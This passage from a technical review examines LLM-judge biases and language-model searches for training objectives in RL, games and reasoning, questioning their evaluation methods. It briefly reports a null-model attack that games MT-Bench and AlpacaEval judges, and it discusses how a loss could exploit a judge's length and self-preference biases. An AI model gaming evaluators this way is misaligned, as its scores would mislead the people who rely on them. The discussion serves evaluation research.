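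It's less clear whether judges still favour the answer shown first. Soumik found almost no such effect, but tested it with two identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used different answers and four families of open models, and found that 55.4 per cent of verdicts flipped when the answers swapped places. Answer order matters for AlpacaEval but not for MT-Bench, where GPT-4 sees one model's answers at a time.

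In the same experiment, Awuni and colleagues measured whether judges favour models from their own family. Each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three. Better writing cannot explain the difference, because the judges were compared on the same answers. The average difference of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in AlpacaEval's top ten. *Play Favorites* (2025) likewise found that GPT and Claude judges favour their own families after controlling for quality, but found no such bias in Llama or Mistral models.

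*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical questions. The judges favoured their own answers even when they weren't told which model had written each one, and telling them made the effect about 8 per cent smaller. Familiar wording may be part of the reason. In Awuni and colleagues' data, text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as text from other families. Controlling for this removed 61 per cent of judges' preference for their own family, although that does not prove that predictability causes the preference.

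Deliberate attacks can push scores much further. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. It scored 9.55 on MT-Bench, above the best verified model at the time, and had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Could a loss exploit these biases?

Training with a preference loss is unlikely to produce an attack like the null model's answer, because the policy learns from fixed pairs of ordinary answers for about 100 updates, without access to the judge's instructions. Many of the judge's biases also cancel out when the search compares candidate losses. GPT-4 may score Gemma's writing too high or too low overall, but every candidate trains the same Gemma model, so this affects all their scores about equally.

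A judge's bias can change the ranking of losses only if the losses produce outputs that differ in length or style. The summarization results suggest that they do. PADLL's summaries had a win rate of 88.54 per cent against human-chosen ones, slightly above DPO's 88.27. After correction for length, PADLL fell to 76.13 and DPO only to 82.82. The hinge loss fell by almost 20 points, from 83.02 to 63.41. The hinge loss and PADLL probably trained the model to write longer summaries than DPO did, and the judge scored longer summaries higher. The MT-Bench average has no length correction, so a loss that encouraged long answers could have gained fitness during the search undetected.

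GPT-4 was also the proposer, but in that role it received only average scores from an unnamed task, and as judge it received the replies but not the code. Self-preference could therefore affect the scores only indirectly, for example if a loss moved Gemma's wording closer to GPT-4's. Lu and colleagues did not test for this by repeating the grading with a judge from another company. Their choice of judge is a bigger concern than their choice of proposer, because GPT-4 models supplied both the fitness scores and most of the tests meant to check them.

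### Several judges

Adding judges from other companies would reduce the influence of any one family's preferences, but by less than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how one sentence relates to another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models tended to make the same mistakes. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

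k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 effective votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 effective votes, when judges chose between two answers, a task closer to what AlpacaEval does.

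Averaging a panel's scores also can't remove a bias that its members share, such as the preference for formatted text in four of Soumik's five judges. Better instructions help some judges. When Soumik asked them to reason step by step, score each answer on set criteria and judge the pair in both orders, agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did not rise significantly for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best combination agreed with people only 71 per cent of the time, counting ties.

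### Repeated runs

Repeating an evaluation helps address noise. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same configuration 23 times on a 95-task test of tool use with an LLM judge. Scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of this variation came from the model's behaviour and some from the judge, which writes new grading criteria on each run.

Training is another source of variation, which grading the same trained model again would miss. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values of some parameters and the order of the data. The variation between models was about twice the 3.4-point margin usually quoted for a test of that size. Variation from training can also depend on the loss. In *CaveBench* (2026), two models trained with SimPO both scored 57.2 per cent, while two trained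 with KTO scored 47.8 and 50.3. Two runs per loss are too few to measure how much the variation differs, but they are a reason not to assume that DPO's noise applies to every candidate.

If the standard deviation on MT-Bench is 0.09, as estimated above, it takes about eight runs of each loss to detect a difference of 0.09 with reasonable confidence. Running every candidate eight times would have taken 3,200 GPU-hours. Running each candidate once, dropping the clearly bad ones and repeating only the finalists would take less compute. Eight runs each for DPO and the seven listed losses would have taken 256 GPU-hours.

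### An untouched test

Even with repeated runs, the winning loss still needs to be tested on a held-out task. The researchers could have used AlpacaEval and summarization to choose among the seven losses and kept the film reviews for a single final comparison between the winner and DPO. This would need no extra training, but they would have to commit to one loss before seeing the film-review results. The final test should also use another kind of grader, ideally human readers. Otherwise, a loss that wins because its outputs match GPT-4's preferences could pass the final test for the same reason.

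### Checkable rewards

Where answers are right or wrong, a program can replace the judge. This is the most complete remedy for judge bias, because length and formatting don't affect the program's score. Giving the judge a reference solution also helps. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade maths answers, it accepted wrong ones in 14 of 20 cases without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

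Scores based on checkable answers are still noisy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models on mathematics problems with 20 random seeds each, without retraining them, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The largest were on competition sets with only 30 or 40 problems, where a single answer is worth about 3 points. Checkable rewards also leave out most of what preference training is for, since no program can check which of two travel posts a reader would prefer.

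## Objectives proposed for control tasks and games

Control tasks and games have built-in scores, such as how far a simulated robot has walked or how many points an agent has won, so a search for objectives in these settings does not need an LLM judge. But an objective that performs best on one robot may perform badly on another.

### The drift function in PPO

PPO's clipped objective is easier to modify when its reward and its penalty are written separately. As before, q is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is the action's advantage. For a single action, PPO maximizes

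q · A − D, where D = max( 0, (q − clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)) · A )

This equals the formula given earlier. With an advantage of 1, ε = 0.2 and q = 1.5, q · A is 1.5 and D is 0.3, so the difference is 1.2, as before. The term q · A rewards the policy for making good actions more likely, and D penalizes it for changing too much. Goldie and colleagues call D the drift function, a term from mirror learning theory. They had a language model replace D and kept the rest of PPO.

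The theory gives guarantees for any drift function that meets three conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is zero when the new policy is the same as the old one.
- Its gradient is also zero at that point.

Together, the conditions on the drift's value prevent an update from making the policy worse. A policy's average advantage over itself is zero, so leaving the policy unchanged scores zero. The best new policy must therefore score at least zero, and because drift is never negative, that policy's average advantage cannot be negative. Under the condition on the gradient, the advantages alone determine the direction of the first update. DiscoPOP would not meet a similar condition, because the term it adds to the DPO loss reverses the first update.

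The guarantees assume that the agent knows the advantages exactly. Even a drift function that is zero everywhere meets all three conditions, although it removes PPO's protection against large updates.

### What o3-mini proposed

Goldie and colleagues followed the conversation format of the DiscoPOP search and used OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini as the proposer. In the prompt, they stated the three conditions and suggested building on q − 1 or log q, both of which are zero when the policy has not changed. They also included PPO's drift function and its score as a warm start. They scored candidates on Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, in one search and on MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games, in another. They then tested the best function from each search on ten environments: the four games, four robots including Ant, a pole-balancing task and the survival game Craftax-Classic.

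The main alternative was a small neural network that computes the drift. An evolution strategy, the method Alfano and colleagues used for preference losses, adjusted the network's weights over many more training runs. Goldie and colleagues also copied the finished network into another of the same size, a smaller one and a short formula. o3-mini's functions did significantly worse than all of these on the environments used in the search, but did best on unseen environments. The researchers find this unsurprising because both functions are close to PPO, which they expect to work across a wide range of tasks.

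The best function from the Ant search is

D = |A| · (log q − ε)² if A > 0 and log q > ε

D = |A| · (log q + ε)² if A < 0 and log q < −ε

and zero otherwise. The best one from the MinAtar search uses x = (log q)/ε:

D = max( 0, A · [ x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2) ] )

Both resemble PPO, but they limit updates quite differently. For ε = 0.2, the table shows the gradient of q · A − D divided by the gradient without any drift function. A value of 1 means training pushes the action's probability in the direction of its advantage at full strength, 0 means there is no push, and a negative value means training pushes the probability back towards the old policy. These figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in training runs.

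| Advantage | q | PPO | Ant function | MinAtar function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Positive | 1.5 | 0 | 0.73 | −3.55 |
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0.40 | −7.59 |
| Negative | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | 0.7 | 0 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | −0.97 | 1 |

PPO stops pushing once a good action's q passes 1.2 or a bad action's q falls below 0.8. With the Ant function, the push on a good action never drops below about 40 per cent of full strength, so the formula never stops the action from becoming more likely. The MinAtar function pulls good actions back strongly but has no effect on bad ones, because its expression in square brackets is never negative and the maximum is therefore zero whenever A is negative. It meets all three conditions even though it lacks PPO's limit on bad actions.

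These differences may matter less in practice. The agents made only two to four passes over each batch of experience, so most actions probably stayed close to q = 1, where all three functions have little effect.

Goldie and colleagues also published part of a dialogue that contains the Ant function and apparently comes from that search. It starts with PPO's drift function, which has a fitness of 0.970. o3-mini's first proposal fails with a programming error, and the corrected version scores 0.975, only 0.005 above PPO. The next two proposals score 0.941 and 0.630. If the dialogue does come from the Ant search, no later proposal beat the corrected version, and the search's result was o3-mini's first idea with a bug fixed.

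The researchers ran each search once because of the cost. They trained 16 agents per environment with the winning function, which measures variation between agents but not between searches. They also tuned the optimizer for each environment, including the unseen ones. When o3-mini's functions needed their own settings, the researchers used values tuned for the starting algorithm. This may have helped functions that behave like PPO. The ranking compares ways of finding a drift function, so it does not show whether o3-mini's functions do better than PPO on unseen tasks.

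### Update rules without value estimates

Goldie and colleagues changed one term of PPO. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson had language models write the whole update rule, and they banned the main ideas behind existing algorithms to see whether genuinely new rules would emerge. Candidates could not use temporal-difference errors like the one in the Atari loss. They also could not bootstrap, which means using the agent's own estimate of the next state's value in a training target, or have an actor-critic structure, in which a learned value estimate (the critic) guides the training of the policy (the actor).

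They ran two searches with GPT-5.2 and two with Claude 4.5 Opus, for 10 generations each. In every generation, the language model wrote at least 24 new candidates by rewriting part of one rule or combining two. Each candidate then trained agents on five tasks:

- balancing a pole (CartPole)
- driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar)
- swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot)
- landing a spacecraft (LunarLander)
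- making a simulated robot run (HalfCheetah).

Each candidate took 25 training runs, with five random seeds per task. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, and a search used about 1,200 GPU-hours, three times as many as the DiscoPOP search.

Fitness was the average score over the five tasks, with each task's score rescaled to between 0 and 1. The best rules from GPT-5.2's two searches scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and those from Claude's two searches scored between 0.37 and 0.47. The choice of language model seems to have made a large difference here, although Sakana AI had found that several models could write usable preference losses, which is an easier problem. Sygkounas and colleagues continued with only the best rule from each GPT-5.2 search.

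One of them, CG-FPD, trains the policy to copy a planner:

1. It learns a model of the environment from experience. Given a compressed description of the current state and an action, the model predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode will end.
2. It samples a number of short action sequences close to what the policy would do, and uses the model to predict where each one leads.
3. It scores the sequences. Predicted reward and survival raise the score, and inconsistent predictions lower it.
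4. It samples new sequences near the best ones and repeats this a few times, a procedure called the cross-entropy method.
5. It averages the first actions of these sequences, weighting each by exp(score/τ), and trains the policy to output the result.

Suppose one sequence scores 1 and begins with the action 0.8, and another scores 0 and begins with −0.2. With τ at 0.5, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the target action is 0.68. If the policy currently outputs 0.3, the main part of the loss is the difference between the two, 0.38. When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the target is instead a probability for each action.

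The initial search prompt also banned cross-entropy methods and imitation learning. CG-FPD uses a cross-entropy method and trains a policy to copy a planner, which is arguably imitation learning. The prompts for changing and combining rules did not repeat these bans, which may explain why the search still produced CG-FPD.

The other winner, DF-CWP-CP, also learns to predict the next state, the reward and the end of the episode, and it estimates the reliability of each prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. It then lets the policy act for a few steps inside the learned model. It scores each step by its predicted reward, minus a penalty if the episode is likely to end, and multiplies this score by all three reliabilities. For example, reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1 scale the score to 72 per cent of its original value. Unreliable predictions also incur a separate penalty.

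The rule limits each step's score to between −1 and 1 and averages the scores, giving later steps less weight. The learned model is differentiable, so the rule can calculate how changes to the policy would affect this average and adjust the policy by gradient descent. An extra term rewards the policy for reaching situations where its actions make a difference, which helps when rewards are rare. Moving averages of earlier policies discourage abrupt changes.

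The average is very close to a return, since it adds up discounted predicted rewards over a few steps, though Sygkounas and colleagues say it is not one. They acknowledge that their algorithms recombine existing mechanisms and are not a fundamentally new kind of update.

### Returns compared with PPO and SAC

The researchers compared both rules with established algorithms on the five search tasks and five others. The table shows mean returns and standard deviations over five agents for eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, CartPole and the similar InvertedPendulum, both rules scored the same as PPO. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard algorithm for continuous actions that relies on learned value estimates. The researchers did not apply it to tasks with a short list of actions.

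| Task | Used in search | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Yes | 246.6 ± 30.9 | – | 241.2 ± 11.0 | 260.6 ± 19.1 |
| MountainCar | Yes | −128.1 ± 44.6 | – | −105.8 ± 10.5 | −108.7 ± 7.3 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −63.5 ± 0.8 | – | −90.6 ± 5.9 | −78.7 ± 8.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 ± 644 | 4,989 ± 2,668 | 2,408 ± 312 | 2,104 ± 247 |
| Reacher | No | −3.15 ± 0.14 | −2.05 ± 0.19 | −2.67 ± 0.15 | −5.43 ± 0.44 |
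| Swimmer | No | 95.0 ± 29.2 | 87.8 ± 23.5 | 247.5 ± 35.5 | 219.8 ± 32.3 |
| Walker2d | No | 3,163 ± 397 | 4,595 ± 252 | 1,604 ± 147 | 1,298 ± 63 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 ± 0.3 | −25.5 ± 0.3 | −27.2 ± 0.9 | −39.9 ± 0.9 |

Each evolved rule has a higher mean return than PPO on four of these tasks and a lower one on the other four. Both beat SAC only on Swimmer, where CG-FPD's return is 2.6 times PPO's. On HalfCheetah, CG-FPD's return is about 1.5 times PPO's but less than half of SAC's. The worst result is on Walker2d, where a two-legged robot has to walk without falling. CG-FPD gets half of PPO's return on that task and about a third of SAC's, and DF-CWP-CP does worse still. Sygkounas and colleagues call the rules competitive with established algorithms, which is fair for PPO but not for SAC. The paper's Pusher results may contain a copying error, since PPO and SAC have exactly the same mean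 and standard deviation.

### Peak returns and unequal tuning

Each of these returns comes from the agent's checkpoint with the highest evaluation score, which the researchers tested again over 100 episodes. The second test removes most of the luck in the original evaluation, but the returns don't reflect what happens later in training, so an agent that masters a task and then loses the skill gets the same credit as one that keeps it. The learning curves of both evolved rules often rise and then fall, and many end below their best level.

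The search itself used peak scores without a second test. An agent that trains for a million steps is evaluated 200 times. If these were independent measurements of an agent that was not improving, the highest would on average be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so luck probably added less than that, but peak scoring still favours rules whose performance fluctuates widely.

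The researchers also gave CG-FPD's planner a value estimate trained with temporal differences. Peak returns fell on all three tasks tested, for example from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, but the agents' results became more consistent. They conclude that CG-FPD is not limited by a lack of long-term value estimates. The experiment only weakly supports this, because peak returns don't measure stability and the tasks did not include Walker2d, where CG-FPD falls furthest behind.

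The evolved rules also had an advantage in tuning. After the search, a language model suggested a range for each constant in a rule. The researchers then tried random values from these ranges in each environment and kept the best. They describe nothing similar for PPO or SAC. Results can depend heavily on such constants, as they did on PPO's ε. The researchers also tuned the constants on the five tasks that the search had not used, so these tasks were held out only when the search chose the form of each rule.

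Sygkounas and colleagues gave every algorithm the same policy network and optimizer settings to isolate the effect of the update rule. But the evolved rules also train several extra networks to predict the environment, so total network size and computation still differ. Their SAC baseline may also be weak. It reaches a return of 4,989 on HalfCheetah, while they cite around 12,750 for strong baselines on an earlier version of the environment. Longer training could explain some of that gap.

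### Losses for learning values

Very few published studies use a language model to propose losses for learning values, such as the temporal-difference loss in the Atari work. Sygkounas and colleagues banned these losses, and Goldie and colleagues did not change the value loss in their PPO experiments.

The main exception is *RLDiscover* (2026), which evolves complete programs for PPO, SAC and DQN, the deep Q-learning method behind the Atari results. The evolved programs learned better than the originals for all three algorithms, and sometimes completed tasks that the originals failed.

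Independent searches repeatedly produced combinations of the same ideas. One is a robust loss, which limits the influence of large errors. Under a squared loss, an error of 10 has ten times the gradient of an error of 1, whereas a loss that becomes a straight line beyond 1 gives both the same gradient. The robust losses in *RLDiscover* also adapt. Another idea is to change the value target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), as training progresses. A simple version would start with a small γ and raise it, so that the agent learns about immediate rewards first. The programs also use schedules that store information from earlier training.

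These ideas recur across searches, which is stronger evidence than a single search could provide, and some carried over to other tasks. But the system edits several interacting components of a program together, so DQN's gains can't be credited to its loss alone. Researchers were also using robust losses for Q-learning long before this work.

The task generator DiscoGen includes tasks in off-policy and offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from stored experience and often rely on value estimates. Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight models from 2025 as research agents on DiscoBench, a fixed selection of DiscoGen tasks from 14 areas of machine learning. The best of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced a valid solution in 66 per cent of attempts. On held-out data, it had an Elo rating of 998, compared with 1,144 for standard human-written code. On the usual Elo scale, the human-written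 code would win about 70 per cent of comparisons.

Many of the failures came from syntax errors or from code that worked only on the search data, for example because it assumed inputs of a particular size. Success rates fell when agents had to write more parts of an algorithm, which suggests that proposing only a loss is easier than proposing a whole update rule. These figures cover many kinds of task, so they do not measure how well the models write value losses, and newer models would probably do better.

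### Update rules for poker and similar games

In poker, where players can't see each other's cards, a good strategy is one that opponents can't take advantage of. A strategy's exploitability is the average amount each player could gain by switching to the best possible reply. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve with Gemini 2.5 Pro to search for rules that reduce exploitability quickly.

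The search started from counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which has no loss function and does not use gradient descent, so the goal was to find an update rule rather than an objective in the usual sense. For each situation a player could face, CFR keeps a running total of each action's regret, meaning how much more the action would have earned than the current strategy. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. Totals of 3, 1 and −2, for example, give probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 per cent. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the strategies played approaches an equilibrium.

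Gemini could rewrite how the program adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. The search began with CFR+, an established variant. Li and colleagues measured each candidate's exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four small games: versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice and Goofspiel, a bidding card game. They calculated exploitability exactly, and the algorithms involve no randomness, so luck could not affect the scores.

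The winning rule, VAD-CFR, was less exploitable than all the established methods in the comparison on 15 of 18 games, including the four from the search. The researchers then removed its parts one at a time. The table shows the typical factor by which exploitability rose after each removal, calculated from their results for the middle half of the games.

| Part removed | Search games | Other games |
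|---|---|---|
| Adjusting to how much regrets fluctuate | 7 | 1.1 |
| Boosting positive regrets by 10 per cent | 9 | 1.6 |
| Predicting the next regrets | 11 million | 8 |
| Discounting negative regrets faster | 16,000 | 12 |
| Leaving the first 500 rounds out of the average | 180,000 | 100 |

The first two parts of VAD-CFR help mainly on the four games used in the search. Li and colleagues wrote a simpler version, WOP-CFR, that keeps only the last three parts. Its exploitability is typically about six times that of VAD-CFR on the search games but 24 per cent lower on the others. A search can therefore overfit even when its scores contain no noise, because a rule can suit those four games too closely.

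WOP-CFR multiplies each old regret total by a discount factor before adding the new regret. In round t, the factor is t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1) for a positive total and t^−0.1/(t^−0.1 + 1) for a negative one. At round 100, these are 0.999 and 0.39. After five more rounds, less than 1 per cent of an old negative total is left, so an action that once did badly can soon be played again.

To choose its next strategy, the rule discounts the totals again and adds part of the latest regret a second time, on the assumption that the next round will resemble the last. It then raises the positive results to the power of 1.5, which favours the leading actions. Results of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 84 and 16 per cent instead of 75 and 25. The program starts averaging after 500 rounds and weights round t in proportion to t².

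The 500-round delay is half of the 1,000 rounds used for scoring. The researchers also ran the other 14 games for 1,000 rounds, so these results do not show whether the delay suits a different number of rounds. Those games were not fully held out for WOP-CFR, because the researchers had the results on them when deciding which parts to keep. Eleven of the 14 belong to the same families as the search games. The paper reports a single evolutionary search, so another run might have found different mechanisms.

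Li and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that builds up a collection of strategies by repeatedly choosing a mixture of them, finding the best reply to that mixture and adding the reply to the collection. Gemini wrote the rule for choosing the mixture, and this rule, too, contained parts that did not help on other games.

The researchers' simplified rule, PM-PSRO, subtracts the collection's average payoff from each strategy's payoff, so payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. It adds up these differences over many rounds and mixes the strategies in proportion to their positive totals. On games not used in the search, exploitability was typically 13 per cent lower than with Gemini's version. The researchers also tested both rules on randomly generated payoff tables for three or more players, unrelated to the card and dice games, with 1,000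 tables of each size. Both rules beat every baseline at every size.

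## Objectives proposed for training reasoning models

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, so a search for objectives in this area does not need an LLM judge. The same check provides the reward for training. Most of these searches start from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and that has become the standard way to train language models to reason.

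### Eight answers to one question

PPO usually trains a second network to estimate what the policy achieves on average, because the advantage compares an action with that average. GRPO drops this network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

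Every token in the answer gets this advantage. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped objective to each token, averages over tokens and answers, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 · 0.875), or 0.331. The correct answer's advantage is 0.875/0.331 = 2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. If four of the eight were correct, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so a correct answer counts for more when the question is harder. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Several of the objectives below try to change that.

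### How POISE searches

POISE, a system by Xia and colleagues, started from GRPO and tried 63 variants of it. Gemini 3 Pro did all the language-model work, from proposing changes to writing reflections. The system used each algorithm to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, making eight passes over 5,000 competition problems and generating eight answers to each.

Every round starts with the choice of parents. POISE rates each algorithm in its archive on four things:

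- its overall score
- whether it offers a combination of benchmark scores that no other algorithm beats across the board
- how much it differs from the rest of the archive
- a statistical prediction of how good its descendants will be.

Gemini drafts several changes to a chosen parent and ranks them by logic, feasibility, novelty and expected improvement. Only the top proposal goes on to coding, training and a written reflection.

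The prediction about descendants allows weak algorithms to become parents. The eventual winner descended from BN-GRPO, which scored 44.2 overall, well below GRPO's 47.8. In 11 of 21 rounds, the parent that led to the best later algorithm was not the highest-scoring one chosen in that round, which Xia and colleagues take as support for keeping weaker parents. But they also compared pairs of parents from the same round, and in 26 of 50 pairs the lower-scoring parent's best descendant outperformed the other parent's. That is close to chance, which is also what we would expect if a score from one training run is a poor measure of how good an algorithm is.

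### Analytic-variance scaling

The best variant, VM-AV-GRPO, combines two main changes to the advantage. The first, analytic-variance scaling, came from its parent, AV-GRPO, which divides by

√(mean of the squared rewards − square of the mean reward)

In the group of eight, the mean of the squared rewards is 0.125 and the square of the mean is 0.0156. The square root of their difference is 0.331, as before, so the advantages are again 2.65 and −0.38. The expression is the textbook shortcut for calculating a standard deviation, so it matches GRPO's scale for any set of rewards.

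AV-GRPO's change is a change only relative to its parent, BN-GRPO. BN-GRPO divided each reward's distance from its group's mean by one scale for the whole batch of questions, so a rare success no longer got a larger boost than other successes at the same distance. AV-GRPO undid that and also set a minimum for the scale. With rewards of 0 and 1 and eight answers, however, the smallest scale above zero is 0.331, so any lower minimum would have no effect on groups with mixed results.

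AV-GRPO still scored 50.9 overall, 3.1 points more than GRPO. It also introduced a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a smaller bonus for randomness in the model's output, and Xia and colleagues caution that its gain reflects several changes made together. The scaling formula can't explain a gain over GRPO, so the gain came from the other changes or from chance.

### Validity masking

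The second change deals with a side effect of the format penalty. Suppose one of the eight answers is correct, three are wrong but properly formatted, and four break the required format. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1 respectively, the four misformatted answers lower the mean to −0.375. The three wrong answers are therefore above average, so training makes them more likely.

Validity masking calculates the mean and the scale from only the properly formatted answers and gives the others a fixed penalty. It also smooths the share of correct answers by adding imaginary correct and incorrect answers to the count. With one of each, the share is (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.333, and the scale is √(0.333 · 0.667), or 0.471. The table compares the advantages. The format penalty of −1 and the amount of smoothing are illustrative.

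| Answers | Reward | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | 1 | 1.98 | 1.41 |
| 3 wrong, proper format | 0 | 0.54 | −0.71 |
| 4 with a broken format | −1 | −0.90 | fixed penalty |

Masking fixes the sign for the wrong answers, which is a sensible correction. But if all eight answers are properly formatted and one is correct, smoothing lowers the correct answer's advantage from 2.65 to 2, although the stated purpose of this line of variants was to strengthen rare successes. If all eight are wrong, the smoothed share is 0.1 and each answer gets −0.33 instead of zero, so the model learns to avoid all eight equally without learning what to do instead. According to POISE's analysis, another variant, FA-GRPO, caused "directionless repulsion" by doing something similar with fixed penalties.

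VM-AV-GRPO also divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the ratio of the answer's length to the average length, within limits, so a wrong answer twice as long as average gets half the penalty. Another mechanism adjusts how random the model's output should be. The search tested these parts together, so the result does not show how much masking contributed.

### Five more problems

The overall score is a weighted average of six maths tests. Three use pass@32, meaning the model answers each problem 32 times and gets credit if any answer is right. On the other three, it answers each problem once. The last column shows how many points each test adds to the difference between the two overall scores.

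| Test | Measure | Weight | GRPO | VM-AV-GRPO | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | pass@32 | 0.20 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 0.67 |
| AIME25 | pass@32 | 0.20 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 3.33 |
| AMC | pass@32 | 0.15 | 84.3 | 88.0 | 0.54 |
| MATH-500 | one answer | 0.15 | 72.4 | 73.6 | 0.18 |
| Minerva | one answer | 0.15 | 24.6 | 24.3 | −0.06 |
| OlympiadBench | one answer | 0.15 | 35.4 | 35.3 | −0.02 |
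| Overall | | | 47.8 | 52.5 | 4.6 |

AIME25, the 2025 edition of an American competition for strong school students, has 30 problems. The rise from 26.7 to 43.3 per cent means the model solved 13 of them instead of 8. The five extra problems account for about 70 per cent of the overall gain.

GRPO may also have been unlucky to solve only 8 problems on AIME25. Nearly all of the two dozen or so variants that beat GRPO overall solved more, as did some that scored lower overall, such as GLA-GRPO, which solved 10. If GRPO had solved 10 as well, VM-AV-GRPO's overall lead would shrink from 4.6 points to 3.3. Xia and colleagues report a single score for each algorithm, with no repeated seeds, so variation between runs can't be measured directly, and the best score among 64 single runs is probably partly luck.

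The gain is also almost entirely in pass@32, and accuracy on single attempts hardly changed. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that GRPO can improve a model's accuracy on single attempts while making it less likely than before training to find a right answer in repeated attempts. Training concentrates the model on fewer kinds of answer. VM-AV-GRPO controls randomness explicitly, so part of its gain may come from preserving variety that GRPO destroys. Testing Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before any of this training would help settle the question, but the results don't include that test.

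The problems in these evaluations, which Xia and colleagues call held out, were separate from the training data. But POISE used the overall score on all six tests to choose parents throughout the search and then to identify the winner, so no test was reserved for a final comparison.

### Asking for shorter answers

In a smaller search with ten variants, Xia and colleagues told POISE in plain language to favour algorithms that shorten the model's answers without losing accuracy. Six variants produced shorter answers, and four of those also scored higher overall than GRPO.

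The best objective, DACE-GRPO, splits the advantage into a part for accuracy and a part for brevity. It applies the brevity part only to correct answers and multiplies it by the share of the group's answers that are correct. If one answer in eight is correct, brevity gets an eighth of its full weight. DACE-GRPO also strengthens the accuracy part on hard questions. The overall score rose to 51.7, while the average answer length fell from 474 words to 336.

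DCBE-GRPO also rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the average correct one, with a weight equal to the square of the share of answers that were correct. Its overall score fell to 27.8 and its answers became a third longer. This variant also adjusted randomness during training, so the brevity formula may not be the cause. The two formulas had the same rationale but opposite results, and it took a full training run to discover this.

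### Checking the winners on a larger model

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer search with a second stage. Its system also started from GRPO, but could draw on a library of ten papers published after GRPO. Over 300 rounds, it trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps per candidate and tested it on six maths benchmarks. Fitness combined accuracy with an LLM judge's opinion of the algorithm, even though a program could check the answers.

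Ten candidates beat GRPO at this stage. Xu and colleagues then tried promising ones on a 14-billion-parameter model and added tests in coding, finance, science and abstract reasoning. They report that three candidates improved significantly in every area. The table gives the maths results for the best and the weakest of the five they list.

| Test | GRPO | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
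| MATH-500 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 82.0 |
| AMC | 67.5 | 80.0 | 72.5 |
| AIME25 | 20.0 | 29.6 | 23.3 |
| AIME24 | 20.0 | 31.7 | 20.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.9 | 51.0 | 45.6 |

Algorithm 1 leads on all five tests, including the larger ones, which makes it more convincing than POISE's winner. Algorithm 5 shows that a gain on the small model can mostly disappear on a larger one. The second stage checks for this, but Xu and colleagues used it to pick the three successes from the ten candidates, so it was the last round of selection rather than a test of an algorithm they had already chosen.

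They describe two of the successful algorithms. One, Pairwise Asymmetric Optimization, compares each answer's reward with that of every other answer in the group. It passes each difference through tanh, which flattens large values, and averages the results. In the group of eight, the correct answer's reward is 1 higher than each of the other seven, so its advantage is tanh(1), or 0.76. Each wrong answer's reward is 1 lower than the correct answer's and equal to the other six, so its advantage is −0.76/7, or −0.11.

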